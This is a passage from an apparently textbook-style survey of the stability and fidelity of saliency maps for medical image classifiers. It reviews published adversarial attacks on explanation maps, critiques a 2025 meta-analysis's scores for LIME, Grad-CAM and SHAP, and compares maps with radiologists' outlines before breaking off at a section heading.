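Fixing the random seed makes the software draw the same masks every time, so the map stops varying. The error remains, and the user sees the same wrong order on every run. A hospital has to run the method several times with different seeds to find out how large the error is. SmoothGrad and the sampling versions of SHAP need the same check.

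### Slope and curvature

The plain gradient involves no chance, yet it can change abruptly. Take a "network" with one pixel and the output

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(100x)$$

Suppose a model's output depends on the value $x$ of one pixel as $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(100x)$. Plotted from 0 to 1, this function looks like a straight line with a faint ripple that never moves the output by more than 0.01. The pixel's attribution on a gradient map is the slope, $f'(x) = 1 + \cos(100x)$. It falls from 2 at $x = 0$ to 0 at $x \approx 0.031$, although the output changes by only 0.031, and is back to 2 at $x \approx 0.063$.

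For a small step, the change in the output is the step times the gradient, and the change in the gradient is the step times the curvature, $f''(x) = -100\sin(100x)$. The gradient never exceeds 2, while the curvature reaches 100. Each differentiation multiplies the ripple by 100, so a ripple of 0.01 in the output becomes one of 1 in the gradient. A function's gradient can therefore change sharply even when its output barely changes.

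Integrated Gradients does better here. With one pixel and a baseline of 0, its attribution is $f(x) - f(0)$, which rises from 0 to 0.031 over the same step. The protection is weaker with many pixels because completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, so they can still shift between pixels.

### Attacks on photographs

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou searched for such steps in real networks in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017; conference version 2019). They took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small classifier, had labelled correctly, and made maps with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. A program then made 300 small changes to each photograph, each in the direction that changed the map most. It could not change any pixel by more than a set limit, such as 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Of the versions that kept the original label, it chose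 the one whose map differed most from the original map.

One version of the attack lowered the attributions of the pixels that had ranked highest, another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a targeted version drew the attributions into a chosen region. In one example, a photograph of a trailer truck kept its label while the map's focus moved to a cloud above the truck.

As a control, Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8. Even then, the maps from before and after the change shared, on average, less than 30% of their 1,000 highest-ranked pixels for each of the three methods. Two unrelated rankings of 50,000 pixels would share about 2% of their top 1,000. The overall shape of the maps changed little, so a reader would probably have seen the same picture with different speckles. The deliberate attacks changed the maps far more. Integrated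 Gradients was the hardest method to attack, but its maps could still be changed.

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute part of the maps' instability to the number of pixels. In a one-layer model, a small step in the worst direction changes the gradient in proportion to the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights are equal in size and their squares add up to 1, that sum is the square root of the number of pixels, which is 32 for an image of 32 by 32 pixels and 224 for one of 224 by 224. Changes too faint to see in any single pixel add up across the whole image, so their combined effect can be greater in larger images. Consistent with this, the attacks worked less well on the small CIFAR-10 photographs than on the ImageNet ones.

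Two years later, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the entire new map. Their program adjusts an image $x_{adv}$ to minimise

$$\|h(x_{adv}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x_{adv}) - g(x)\|^2$$

where $h$ is the saliency map, $h^t$ the map the attacker wants, $g$ the network's output and $x$ the original image. The left-hand term pulls the map towards the target, and the right-hand term holds the output still, with $\gamma$ setting the balance between them.

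They ran the attack on VGG-16, using 100 photographs for each of six methods, including the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation. Each target was the map of another photograph chosen at random. The attack gave a picture of a dog the map of a cat, and in a separate demonstration it made the map spell out a sentence about the manipulation. It changed no photograph's predicted class, and the median change in the network's output was about 0.001. Results were comparable on three other networks, including DenseNet-121.

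At least for Guided Backpropagation, the map and the prediction can change independently. Nie and colleagues changed VGG-16's prediction while the map stayed almost the same, and Dombrowski and colleagues replaced the map without changing the prediction.

### The geometric account

With thousands of pixels, an attacker can change the slope without changing the output at all, which is impossible with one pixel. The images that give the network exactly the same output form a surface, like a contour line on a hill. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, just as the steepest way up is perpendicular to the contour line. Someone who walks along the contour line stays at the same height, but the uphill direction turns as the line bends. Similarly, moving an image along the surface where it curves turns the gradient while the output stays the same.

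How quickly it turns depends on the curvature. On a round hill where the contour is a circle with a radius of 100 metres, ten metres of walking turn the uphill direction by about 6 degrees. On a mound with a radius of 5 metres, the same walk turns it by 115 degrees. Dombrowski and colleagues prove a general version of this for smooth networks:

$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, p_0) \le \beta\, C\; d(p, p_0)$$

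Here $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $d$ is the distance between images $p$ and $p_0$ along the surface, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature nearby. The constant $C$ depends on the weights.

The number $\beta$ describes how sharply the network's units switch on. A ReLU has a corner at zero, so the surfaces of a ReLU network are flat pieces joined at kinks, where the curvature is infinite. Softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta x})$, rounds off the corner, and a smaller $\beta$ rounds it more. The theorem proves that a network with low curvature has a stable gradient, but because it gives only an upper limit, a highly curved network may still have a stable gradient for some images.

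The proof suggests a defence, which Dombrowski and colleagues tested by replacing the network's ReLUs with softplus units ($\beta$ of about 1) only when computing a map. This recovered the original maps for manipulated images, and direct attacks on the smoothed maps were much less successful. SmoothGrad protected gradient maps about as well, but it needs 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one.

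A smoothed map is more stable, but it describes a smoother function than the one that makes the prediction. Dombrowski and colleagues mention in their supplement that, as $\beta$ gets smaller, gradient maps come to resemble those from Guided Backpropagation and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which tend to lose information from the network's later layers. The resemblance doesn't prove that heavy smoothing also loses this information, but anyone who adopts the defence should repeat the randomisation test on the smoothed maps.

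### Attacks on chest radiographs

The fullest study of such attacks in radiology is *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, by Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. They used 191,229 frontal chest radiographs from CheXpert, a public collection, and 7,022 brain MR images. They used most of the radiographs to train and tune two networks, a DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-152, to recognise five findings: partial collapse of the lung, an enlarged heart, consolidation, oedema and fluid around the lung. The test set had 202 radiographs, so the results for maps are based on far fewer radiographs than the total.

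Zhang and colleagues set two conditions for a trustworthy map. It should change when the prediction changes substantially, which they call sensitivity, and stay the same when the prediction does, which they call robustness. To test sensitivity, they used a program to alter the film to reverse the prediction while keeping the map fixed. To test robustness, they used it to move the map towards a square in the top right corner while keeping the prediction fixed.

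To score both tests, they introduced the prediction–saliency correlation, or PSC:

1. For every film $i$, compute the prediction $p_i$ and the map $m_i$, before and after the alteration.
2. Measure the change in each with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between two distributions that is 0 if they are identical. With logarithms to base 2 it is 1 if they don't overlap at all.
3. Take the Pearson correlation of the two changes over all $N$ films.

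$$\text{PSC} = \text{corr}_{i}\big(\text{JSD}(p_i, p_i'),\ \text{JSD}(m_i, m_i')\big)$$

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the probability of a partly collapsed lung falls from 67.1% to 2%, a divergence of 0.40 if the only outcomes are "present" and "absent". A PSC of 1 would mean that changes in the map are exactly proportional to changes in the prediction, and they call anything above 0.5 a high correlation.

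The table below shows the results for DenseNet-121, averaged over the five findings. SSIM compares the map of the altered film with the map named in the column heading.

| Method | Prediction reversed: SSIM to original map | PSC | Prediction kept: SSIM to original map | SSIM to corner square | PSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Gradient times input | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
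| Grad-CAM | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| XRAI | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.09 |

When the program reversed the predictions, the network's AUC fell from 0.88 to between 0.01 and 0.04, depending on the method under attack, yet the maps stayed similar to the originals. When it kept the predictions unchanged, the AUC remained 0.88 and every map was closer to the corner square than to its original. ResNet-152 gave similar results, with PSC values from 0.04 to 0.25 for sensitivity and 0.01 to 0.06 for robustness. Zhang and colleagues reached similar conclusions with a third network, trained on the brain images.

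The SSIM columns are better evidence than the PSC. The PSC is a correlation, so it needs the predictions to vary, but the robustness attack keeps them almost unchanged. Suppose the prediction changes for four films are 0.001, 0.002, 0.001 and 0.002. If the map changes are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.02, the maps have barely changed, and the PSC is 0. If the map changes are 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, the maps have changed a lot, and the PSC is still 0. We would therefore expect a low PSC in this test from both stable and unstable methods.

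A gradient map that stays the same while the prediction reverses may be correct. For example, a linear model has the same gradient for every image. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, however, produce attributions that are supposed to account for the logit, so these should change with the prediction. The fall from 67.1% to 2% lowers the logit by 4.6. If the attack spreads this change evenly over a film of 224 by 224 pixels, each attribution changes by less than 0.0001. Together these changes account for the reversal, but neither SSIM nor a radiologist would detect them in the map's colours.

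### A commercial prototype and two readers

Attackers outside a laboratory seldom have a product's weights, so Zhang and colleagues used three networks of their own to make altered films, then fed the films to an unnamed company's research prototype. The prototype's average AUC over four findings fell by 8.6%, while its maps kept an SSIM above 0.88. The attack worked on software whose internals the researchers had never seen, which is a security concern, but it did far less damage than the attack on their own networks. It is also unclear how much a map should change when the AUC falls by 8.6%.

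After practising on 150 labelled pairs of films, two radiologists tried to identify the altered film in 270 pairs, each showing an original beside its altered version. The reader with 15 years of experience in chest imaging was right in 121 pairs (44.8%), and the reader with two years of postdoctoral experience was right in 63 (23.3%). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the alterations are hard to spot and suggest that experience helps.

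If the readers had to choose one film from every pair, guessing would have given about 135 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 8. A score of 121 is compatible with guessing. A score of 63 is almost nine standard deviations too low, so the less experienced reader must have seen a difference between the films and usually mistaken the altered one for the original. The alterations were therefore probably visible, at least side by side, though in practice a radiologist would see only the altered film.

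### Contrast, compression and speckle

Attacks show that misleading alterations exist, but not that they occur by accident. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues compared attacks with ordinary image damage. They tested ten methods on four convolutional networks and four transformers, using photographs of skin lesions, chest X-rays of children and cross-sectional retinal scans.

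Their attack, on 100 images per method, lowered the attributions of the highest-ranked pixels without changing the prediction, and could alter each pixel by at most 2 on the scale of 0 to 255. For ordinary damage they lowered the contrast, applied JPEG compression or added speckle noise to all the test images. These are the average SSIM values for three of the methods, for a DenseNet-121 and the skin photographs:

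| Change to the image | Accuracy afterwards | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the map | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Lower contrast | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| JPEG compression | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Speckle noise | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The network's accuracy was 0.92 on undamaged photographs and hardly changed under lower contrast, so lower contrast is the fairest test of accidental instability. Grad-CAM did well on that test, but the plain gradient's SSIM was only 0.41, and 0.27 under attack. For a hospital that uses Grad-CAM on this network, an attacker is therefore a greater risk than a contrast setting. On another network, ConvNeXt, however, Grad-CAM's SSIM under lower contrast was only 0.60.

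Repetto and colleagues conclude that maps change substantially even when predictions do not. That holds for the attacks, but compression and speckle lowered this network's accuracy by 17 or 18 points, and the averages include images whose prediction changed. A faithful map should change for those images. Isolating instability would require averaging only over images that kept their prediction.

They also find SmoothGrad the most robust method overall for convolutional networks, but its scores barely vary with the type of damage. On ConvNeXt, the SSIM was 0.81 under attack and speckle, and 0.82 under lower contrast and compression. SmoothGrad adds fresh random noise on every run, so it is quite possible that two runs on the same undamaged photograph would also score about 0.8. In that case, most of the measured instability would come from this noise rather than from the damage. Running SmoothGrad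 twice on each clean image would settle this.

Measured stability also depends on the choice of similarity measure. Repetto and colleagues introduce an agreement score, $\rho$, which averages each map over blocks of 3 by 3 pixels before comparing the two, so that a highlight can shift to a neighbouring pixel without penalty. The plain gradient looks rather stable under attack on this score, at 0.73 for the DenseNet-121 and skin photographs. They take this to mean that the broad structure of the maps survives. The score could also be high because gradient maps spread faint speckles over the entire image, so that any two of them overlap considerably. Scoring the maps of two different patients against each other would show which explanation is right.

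For the transformers, AttnLRP, a version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, was much more robust to the attacks than LibraGrad, which changes the rules of backpropagation. SSIM ranged from 0.53 to 1.00 for AttnLRP and from 0.27 to 0.59 for LibraGrad. The ten methods did not include LIME or SHAP, though a 2025 meta-analysis gives pooled noise figures for SHAP.

### A faithful map of an unstable model

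The maps' defenders have a good reply, which Ghorbani and colleagues made themselves in 2017. The gradient measures the network's sensitivity at one particular image, and it does so correctly for both the original and the altered version. If the two maps differ, the network's sensitivity differs, so on this view the fragility belongs to the network rather than the method.

A faithful map can change even when the prediction does not. Suppose two features contribute 1.5 and 0.5 to the logit of the original film, and 0.5 and 1.5 to that of the altered one. Both logits are 2.0, but a faithful map has to change because the features' contributions have changed.

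Recent work shows that medical networks do rely on fragile patterns. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns that predict the right class but that a tiny alteration can switch to another class. They trained a network on each of five image collections, then altered every correctly classified image imperceptibly until the network assigned it to a randomly chosen class. They labeled each altered image with that class and used the results as a new training set. To a specialist, the new set would look like the old images with the wrong labels, and the fragile patterns were the only systematic link between image and label.

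A second network, trained only on this set, classified real chest X-rays of children with a balanced accuracy of 81.62%, where guessing gives 50%. On microscope images of tissue it reached 59.24%, where guessing gives 11%. The fragile patterns therefore carry information about the classes, and a network trained in the ordinary way is likely to use them.

Mouton and colleagues also used adversarial training to train networks to ignore such patterns. This method shows the network altered images during training and penalises it if its output changes. For tissue images, this lowered accuracy on undamaged test images from 88.55% to 76.08%, but raised accuracy on those with blur, noise or similar damage from 24.89% to 45.78%. It helped with damaged images in every collection except the chest X-rays. All the images were only 32 by 32 pixels, so the size of these effects on full radiographs is unknown.

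The same paper shows gradient maps of a CT slice through a kidney. An imperceptible alteration to the slice changes the ordinary network's map markedly but leaves the adversarially trained network's map almost the same. The alteration also caused the ordinary network to give the wrong answer, so a faithful map should have changed. The example doesn't show whether that network's map would change if its prediction stayed the same.

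Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, kept each map's formula fixed and changed only how they trained the network. They used pictures of clothing and everyday objects, not medical images, and compared maps for 1,000 test images per collection that all the networks classified correctly. After adversarial training, gradient and Integrated Gradients maps changed less under random noise that didn't change the prediction. Because only the training differed, this is direct evidence that part of the instability comes from the network.

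Their second measure, relative output stability, gave the opposite result. It divides the change in the map by the change in the logits, and lower values are better. For the gradient, adversarial training raised it from 11.03 to 13.12 on the clothing pictures and from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10. Bhusal and colleagues interpret this to mean that the maps fluctuate even when the output hardly changes. But adversarial training steadies the output, so the ratio can rise even when the map becomes more stable. For example, if the map's change falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the output's from 0.2 to 0.08, the ratio rises from 2 to 2.5.

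To reduce the fluctuation, Bhusal and colleagues added a layer that blurs the network's early feature maps during training and use. The layer lowered the ratio to 11.77 on the clothing pictures, but only from 2.55 to 2.54 on CIFAR-10. The more stable networks were also less accurate. On a set of larger photographs, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training, and to 66.6% when the blurring layer was added. Few hospitals would accept that loss for steadier maps. The 65 people in a user study found the new maps more trustworthy, but they were judging how the maps looked.

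The reply also can't explain why a map changes between two runs of LIME on the same image. It is hard to believe for the corner square in the radiograph study, because the network would have had to switch from relying on the chest to relying on the same corner in film after film, with no change in accuracy.

### Telling the two apart

None of these studies measured what the network depended on before and after the image changed, which would show whether the map or the model is unstable. A researcher would take a film and an altered version with the same prediction but a different map, change each region of both in turn, and record the effect on the logit. If the regional effects of the two films correlate at 0.95 and their maps at 0.3, the maps are unstable. If the effects also correlate at only 0.3, and have shifted to the regions the new map highlights, the model is unstable and the map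 accurately reflects the shift. Synthetic films would avoid the problem of how to fill a removed region.

The corner square allows a quicker check. The corner of a chest radiograph is often nearly black, so blanking it leaves a fairly ordinary film. If the map has moved to the corner but the logit stays at 2.0 when the corner is blanked, the map is highlighting a region that doesn't support the diagnosis.

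Whether an unstable map is misleading may depend on the size of the change in the image. Take a model with one pixel $x$ as input and output $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(100x)$. Raising the pixel by 0.001 increases the output by 0.002 at $x = 0$ and by almost nothing at $x = 0.031$, so at this scale the model is unstable and the gradient is right. Raising it by 0.5 increases the output by 0.497 from the first point and 0.503 from the second. At this larger scale, which is the relevant one for a radiologist asking about an opacity, the model is steady, and a gradient map that drops from 2 at the first point to almost 0 at the second is misleading.

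*Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (Sengupta and Anastasio, 2026) describes a matrix $F(x)$ that could be used to find the scale at which a gradient stops being informative. The matrix predicts how far a small alteration $\delta$ to the image will shift the classifier's probabilities, by about $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top F(x)\,\delta$. For a network with two classes, $F(x)$ consists of the gradient multiplied by itself, so it can't independently check a gradient map. But a researcher could enlarge $\delta$ step by step and compare the predicted shift with the real one. If the two diverge while the alteration is still invisible, the gradient map describes the network's response only to changes that no radiologist could see.

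## The 2025 meta-analysis that gave LIME 0.81, Grad-CAM 0.54 and SHAP 0.38

Most tests of fidelity and stability cover a few methods on a few networks, and their rankings often conflict. A meta-analysis pools many such studies to try to get a clearer answer. Singh, Hathaway and colleagues published one for medical imaging, *Beyond Post hoc Explanations*, in *Bioengineering* in August 2025. It ranks LIME far ahead of Grad-CAM, with SHAP last.

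The meta-analysis searched four databases for peer-reviewed studies from 2019 to 2024 and found 847 papers. Screening the titles and abstracts left 142, and reading the full texts left 67, of which 23 were in radiology, 19 in pathology and 25 in ophthalmology.

Their measure of fidelity is the correlation between the importance a map assigns to regions and the effect of masking those regions. The procedure they describe records the network's confidence in the original image, masks the regions in stages, and calculates the Pearson correlation between the attributions and the changes in the prediction. A score of 1 means that the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. These are the pooled scores, with 95% confidence intervals:

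| Specialty | Studies | LIME | Grad-CAM | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 67 | 0.81 (0.78–0.84) | 0.54 (0.51–0.57) | 0.38 (0.35–0.41) |
| Radiology | 23 | 0.82 (0.79–0.85) | 0.55 (0.51–0.59) | 0.38 (0.34–0.42) |
| Pathology | 19 | 0.81 (0.78–0.84) | 0.52 (0.48–0.56) | 0.39 (0.35–0.43) |
| Ophthalmology | 25 | 0.81 (0.77–0.85) | 0.54 (0.50–0.58) | 0.37 (0.33–0.41) |

Singh and colleagues measure stability as the rank correlation between the maps produced before and after adding random noise to the image. With noise at 10% of the maximum brightness, SHAP's correlation was 0.89 in radiology but 0.42 in ophthalmology. They also report that interpretable models had a lower AUC than black boxes, by 0.063 in radiology, 0.058 in pathology and 0.071 in ophthalmology, which they summarise as a penalty of 5 to 7%. They would accept that penalty for the riskiest decisions, such as emergency diagnosis,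 and allow black boxes with ordinary saliency maps for tasks such as screening mammography.

### Two accounts of LIME

Singh and colleagues give LIME a score of 0.81, but later in the same article they write that LIME and SHAP achieve only 30–40% fidelity. That range fits SHAP's 0.38 but is less than half of LIME's score. Perhaps the sentence was left over from a draft with other figures.

The pessimistic account may already be spreading. In *Beyond Explainability*, a March 2026 essay for the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, Hackstadt writes that a 2025 meta-analysis found low fidelity scores for explanation techniques in medical imaging. This is probably the meta-analysis discussed here, but Hackstadt doesn't mention that LIME scored 0.81.

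Singh and colleagues also conclude that post-hoc explanations misrepresent the model's reasoning "in 55–68% of cases". They don't explain where this range comes from. Subtracting the scores in their table from 1 gives values from 0.18 to 0.63. The subtraction would be a mistake in any case, because a correlation is not a share of cases. Here is an invented film with four regions and two maps of it:

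| Region | Effect of masking | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heart border | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Rib | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Letters | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Map A's correlation with the effects is 0.4 and map B's is 0.8, but map A correctly ranks the opacity first, while map B ranks the heart border first. Which map is misleading depends on what the reader wants to know. The 0.4 cannot mean that map A is wrong in 60% of cases, because there is only one case.

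Averaging the correlation over many films doesn't give the frequency of misleading maps either. If 100 maps all score 0.4, they are all equally imperfect. If 40 maps score 1 and 60 score 0, the average is still 0.4, but 60% of the maps are useless. To report a frequency, someone would have to define what makes a map misleading and count the maps that meet the definition.

Attributions can correlate perfectly with the effects of removing regions and still be wrong, because correlation ignores their overall scale. When Garreau and Mardaoui's shape is cut into four superpixels, each attribution is only an eighth of the effect of removing that piece. If all other regions have an attribution and an effect of zero, the correlation is still exactly 1.

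### Whose networks the noise tests used

In the methods section, Singh and colleagues describe adding noise at levels from 0 to 30%, computing new maps and estimating confidence intervals by resampling, as if they had run an experiment. To do this for 67 published studies, they would have needed the studies' networks and images, and they don't mention obtaining them. If each original team ran the tests instead, dozens of teams would have had to choose compatible protocols, but Singh and colleagues list the lack of standard protocols for fidelity as a limitation. So it is unclear whether 0.89 and 0.42 are new measurements or summaries of old ones.

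The meta-analysis attributes its noise protocol to Ghorbani and colleagues, whose random control changed each pixel by only about 3% of the brightness range. Noise at 10% is more than three times as strong. A radiologist would see it as grain, and it might well change the model's prediction. The protocol doesn't remove images whose prediction changed, so some of the apparent instability may reflect real changes in the prediction.

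In the abstract, Singh and colleagues compare a 53% degradation for SHAP in ophthalmology with 11% in radiology. The 11% matches the fall from a perfect correlation of 1 to radiology's 0.89. The 53% matches the fall from 0.89 to ophthalmology's 0.42, which is the gap between the two specialties, not the effect of adding noise to a retinal image. Measured from 1, the loss in ophthalmology is 58%, so the abstract slightly understates the finding. Some versions of SHAP give different maps of the same clean image, so part of the 58% could be sampling error. The result at 0% noise would show how much, but the text doesn't include it.

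Singh and colleagues give figures in the text for only three of the nine combinations of method and specialty, the third being 0.82 for Grad-CAM in pathology. They suggest that SHAP does well in radiology because attribution methods suit high-contrast images. But they also classify LIME as an attribution method, and they report that it degraded substantially in radiology.

### How many studies stand behind each score

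The study counts in the table add up to 67 for every method, but a study needed to cover only one of the three methods to be included, and could report stability or performance instead of fidelity. The counts are probably the total number of studies in each specialty, so they don't show how many measured LIME's fidelity.

Some of the 67 studies seem not to meet the entry criteria. Singh and colleagues required a comparison between interpretable and black-box models and excluded studies that dealt only with segmentation, the outlining of structures in an image. But they dropped 36 of the 67 from their AUC comparison, citing insufficient results for both kinds of model in 19 and a focus solely on segmentation in another 6.

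Checking the scores would require the individual results. The article has 38 references, including those for the statistical software, so it can't cite all 67 studies. Singh and colleagues say that the supplement contains the reporting checklist, the search strategies and a list of excluded studies, and that the raw extraction forms and code are available on request.

### What pooling does to studies that disagree

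Singh and colleagues report heterogeneity, or $I^2$, above 75% for all comparisons. This statistic estimates how much of the variation between studies goes beyond chance:

$$I^2 = \frac{Q - (k-1)}{Q}$$

Here $k$ is the number of studies. $Q$ is the sum of the studies' squared distances from the pooled score, each divided by that study's sampling variance. If 67 studies differed only by chance, $Q$ would be about 66 and $I^2$ about zero. An $I^2$ of 75% corresponds to a $Q$ of 264, four times the value expected by chance.

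The 2025 meta-analysis uses a random-effects model, the usual choice, which assumes that the studies have different true values and estimates their average. The confidence interval describes only this average, so a hospital can't read LIME's 0.78–0.84 as the range to expect on its own neural network.

The likely range is much wider. LIME's interval implies a standard error of about 0.015. If all 67 studies counted equally, their scores must have had a standard deviation of about $0.015 \times \sqrt{67} \approx 0.125$. With an $I^2$ of 75%, a standard deviation of about 0.11 would remain after removing chance variation. The true score in a new study could then be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1 for LIME, and from about 0.3 to 0.75 for Grad-CAM. If each score came from only 20 studies, the same calculation would give narrower ranges that no longer overlap, so the missing study counts matter.

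Specialty explains almost none of the variation, since LIME scores 0.81 or 0.82 in all three. Singh and colleagues found the same pattern across dataset sizes. Differences between the tests are therefore a likely cause. Poolpol and colleagues showed on breast MRI that changing how masked patches are filled could remove nearly all of Grad-CAM's advantage over a random order.

Such differences can make one method rank above another even when both are equally faithful. Suppose each study uses either a lenient test, which gives both LIME and SHAP 0.8, or a strict one, which gives both 0.4. If 15 of 20 LIME studies but only 5 of 20 SHAP studies use the lenient test, LIME averages 0.7 and SHAP averages 0.5. A random-effects model would widen the intervals around these averages but would not remove the bias.

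Kernel SHAP uses LIME's regression with different weights, so a gap of 0.43 between LIME and SHAP is surprising. Some studies may have used the R² of LIME's linear fit as its fidelity score, which other methods don't have. Others may have used gradient-based versions of SHAP, which score single pixels. The pooled figures don't distinguish between these possibilities.

A fairer comparison would use only studies that tested both methods on the same network with the same masking, subtract one score from the other within each study, and pool the differences. Singh and colleagues write that many of their studies compared several methods, so the data for this may exist.

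### The accuracy gap

A loss of 0.06 or 0.07 in AUC would seriously challenge Rudin's view that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth. Singh and colleagues suggest that the gap may be a fundamental limit of the architectures, but their data can't establish that because published studies include only the models that people happened to build.

Their examples of interpretable models are logistic regression, decision trees and generalised additive models, which usually take a table of measurements as input. Reducing a radiograph to a dozen measurements may itself cause the loss of accuracy. Rudin's prototype networks work directly on images, and she found them about as accurate as ordinary networks.

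There is also little evidence to pool. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a scoping review, covers 371 studies from 2017 to 2024. Of these, 305 used post-hoc methods, only 21 (5.7%) relied on inherently transparent models, and 45 combined the two.

Singh and colleagues partly reconstructed the AUCs from each study's sensitivity, the share of sick patients the model detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. Each pair gives only one point on the curve. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, joining that point to the corners with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.85. A smooth curve, which assumes that the scores of sick and healthy patients form two bell curves of equal width, gives 0.93. This difference is larger than the reported gap, although much of it would cancel if they used the same method for both kinds of model.

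### Evidence on physicians

Singh and colleagues cite a 2021 article by Ghassemi and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* as a "landmark study" showing that physicians who saw saliency maps were more likely to accept incorrect AI suggestions. The article is a viewpoint and does not report an experiment on physicians.

Other citations have similar problems. The five references for the claim that explanations can reduce diagnostic accuracy include a survey of brain tumour segmentation, the PRISMA guideline on reporting systematic reviews, and this viewpoint. Singh and colleagues also claim that physicians make better referrals when they see the model's uncertainty, but the paper they cite is, judging by its title, a review of uncertainty methods in deep learning. They list demonstrating better clinical outcomes as one of their contributions, but their results section contains no clinical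 outcomes.

None of this makes the concern about physicians unfounded, since even Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge studies in which explanations did harm.

### The stated limits and the findings that remain

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they included only publications in English and that journals may favour positive results, which would inflate the fidelity scores. They name two checks for this bias in their methods but give no results for either. They also accept that the lack of standard fidelity tests may have biased their analysis, and that their measures may not capture how the quality of an explanation affects clinical decisions. The journal does not appear to have published a correction.

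The meta-analysis's finding that studies disagree far more than chance would explain is more credible than any of its averages, because it agrees with direct comparisons of fidelity tests. It also means that no single number describes LIME's fidelity on medical images. The difference between SHAP's scores in radiology and ophthalmology is plausible, since Kowsar and colleagues also found that a method's rank changes with the type of image, but the origin of these scores is so uncertain that they add little to that evidence. A hospital choosing between LIME and Grad-CAM would learn more by running both on its own network, masking the same regions in the same way, than from the difference between 0.81 and 0.54.

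## Whether saliency maps expose shortcuts and help clinicians

Even after measuring the fidelity of its saliency maps, a hospital must decide whether to show them to anyone, and Hatherley and colleagues would base that decision on results. A map may help a radiologist find a nodule she had missed even if it slightly misrepresents the network, or tell her nothing new even if it is perfectly faithful. Several teams have tested such uses directly by comparing maps with radiologists' outlines, planting shortcuts to see whether the maps revealed them, or giving maps to clinicians and counting correct diagnoses.

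### Marking the disease

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten chest findings. The methods were Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Integrated Gradients, Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and occlusion. Two radiologists outlined the findings on test X-rays from CheXpert as the ground truth. Three other radiologists independently outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, which showed how closely one expert can be expected to match another. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best, so Saporta and colleagues used it for the main comparison.

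It still did worse than the radiologists. Averaged over the ten findings, its overlap with the true outlines (the shared area divided by the total area covered) was 24.0% lower than theirs, and its hit rate in the pointing game was 29.4% lower. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2% for overlap and 65.9% for hits. The maps overlapped large findings better than small ones and did worse on long or irregular shapes.

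Some of this follows from Grad-CAM's coarse grid. At the image size that Saporta and colleagues used, a DenseNet-121's final feature map has 10 by 10 cells, each 32 pixels wide. A catheter may be only a few pixels wide, so the hottest point of the enlarged map can easily land beside it. The network recognised tubes, pacemakers and other devices with an AUC of 0.969, but the maps' hottest points fell on them only 35.5% of the time. The network may well have been responding to the devices, and the maps may have been too coarse to mark them.

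Grad-CAM's overlap was better than the radiologists' on two findings, collapsed lung tissue and consolidation. For consolidation, it was more than twice theirs. This probably reflects how much radiologists disagree about where a consolidation ends, because Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly higher than theirs on any finding.

Saporta and colleagues point out that poor overlap has two possible causes. The network may use the wrong part of the film and the map may show this correctly, or the network may use the right part and the map may show the wrong one. The outlines alone don't show which cause applies. In either case, the map doesn't help a doctor find the disease.

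*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) found a similar gap. The team trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on films from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States and tested them on 520 findings from the same radiologist benchmark. The hottest Grad-CAM pixel fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with the DenseNet and 38.1% with the transformer, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists' points. The rate varied widely between diseases. The DenseNet's maps hit an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time on the NIH films, but hit thickening of the lung's lining 5.3% of the time on films from two hospitals in Hanoi.

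### Maps that resemble a template

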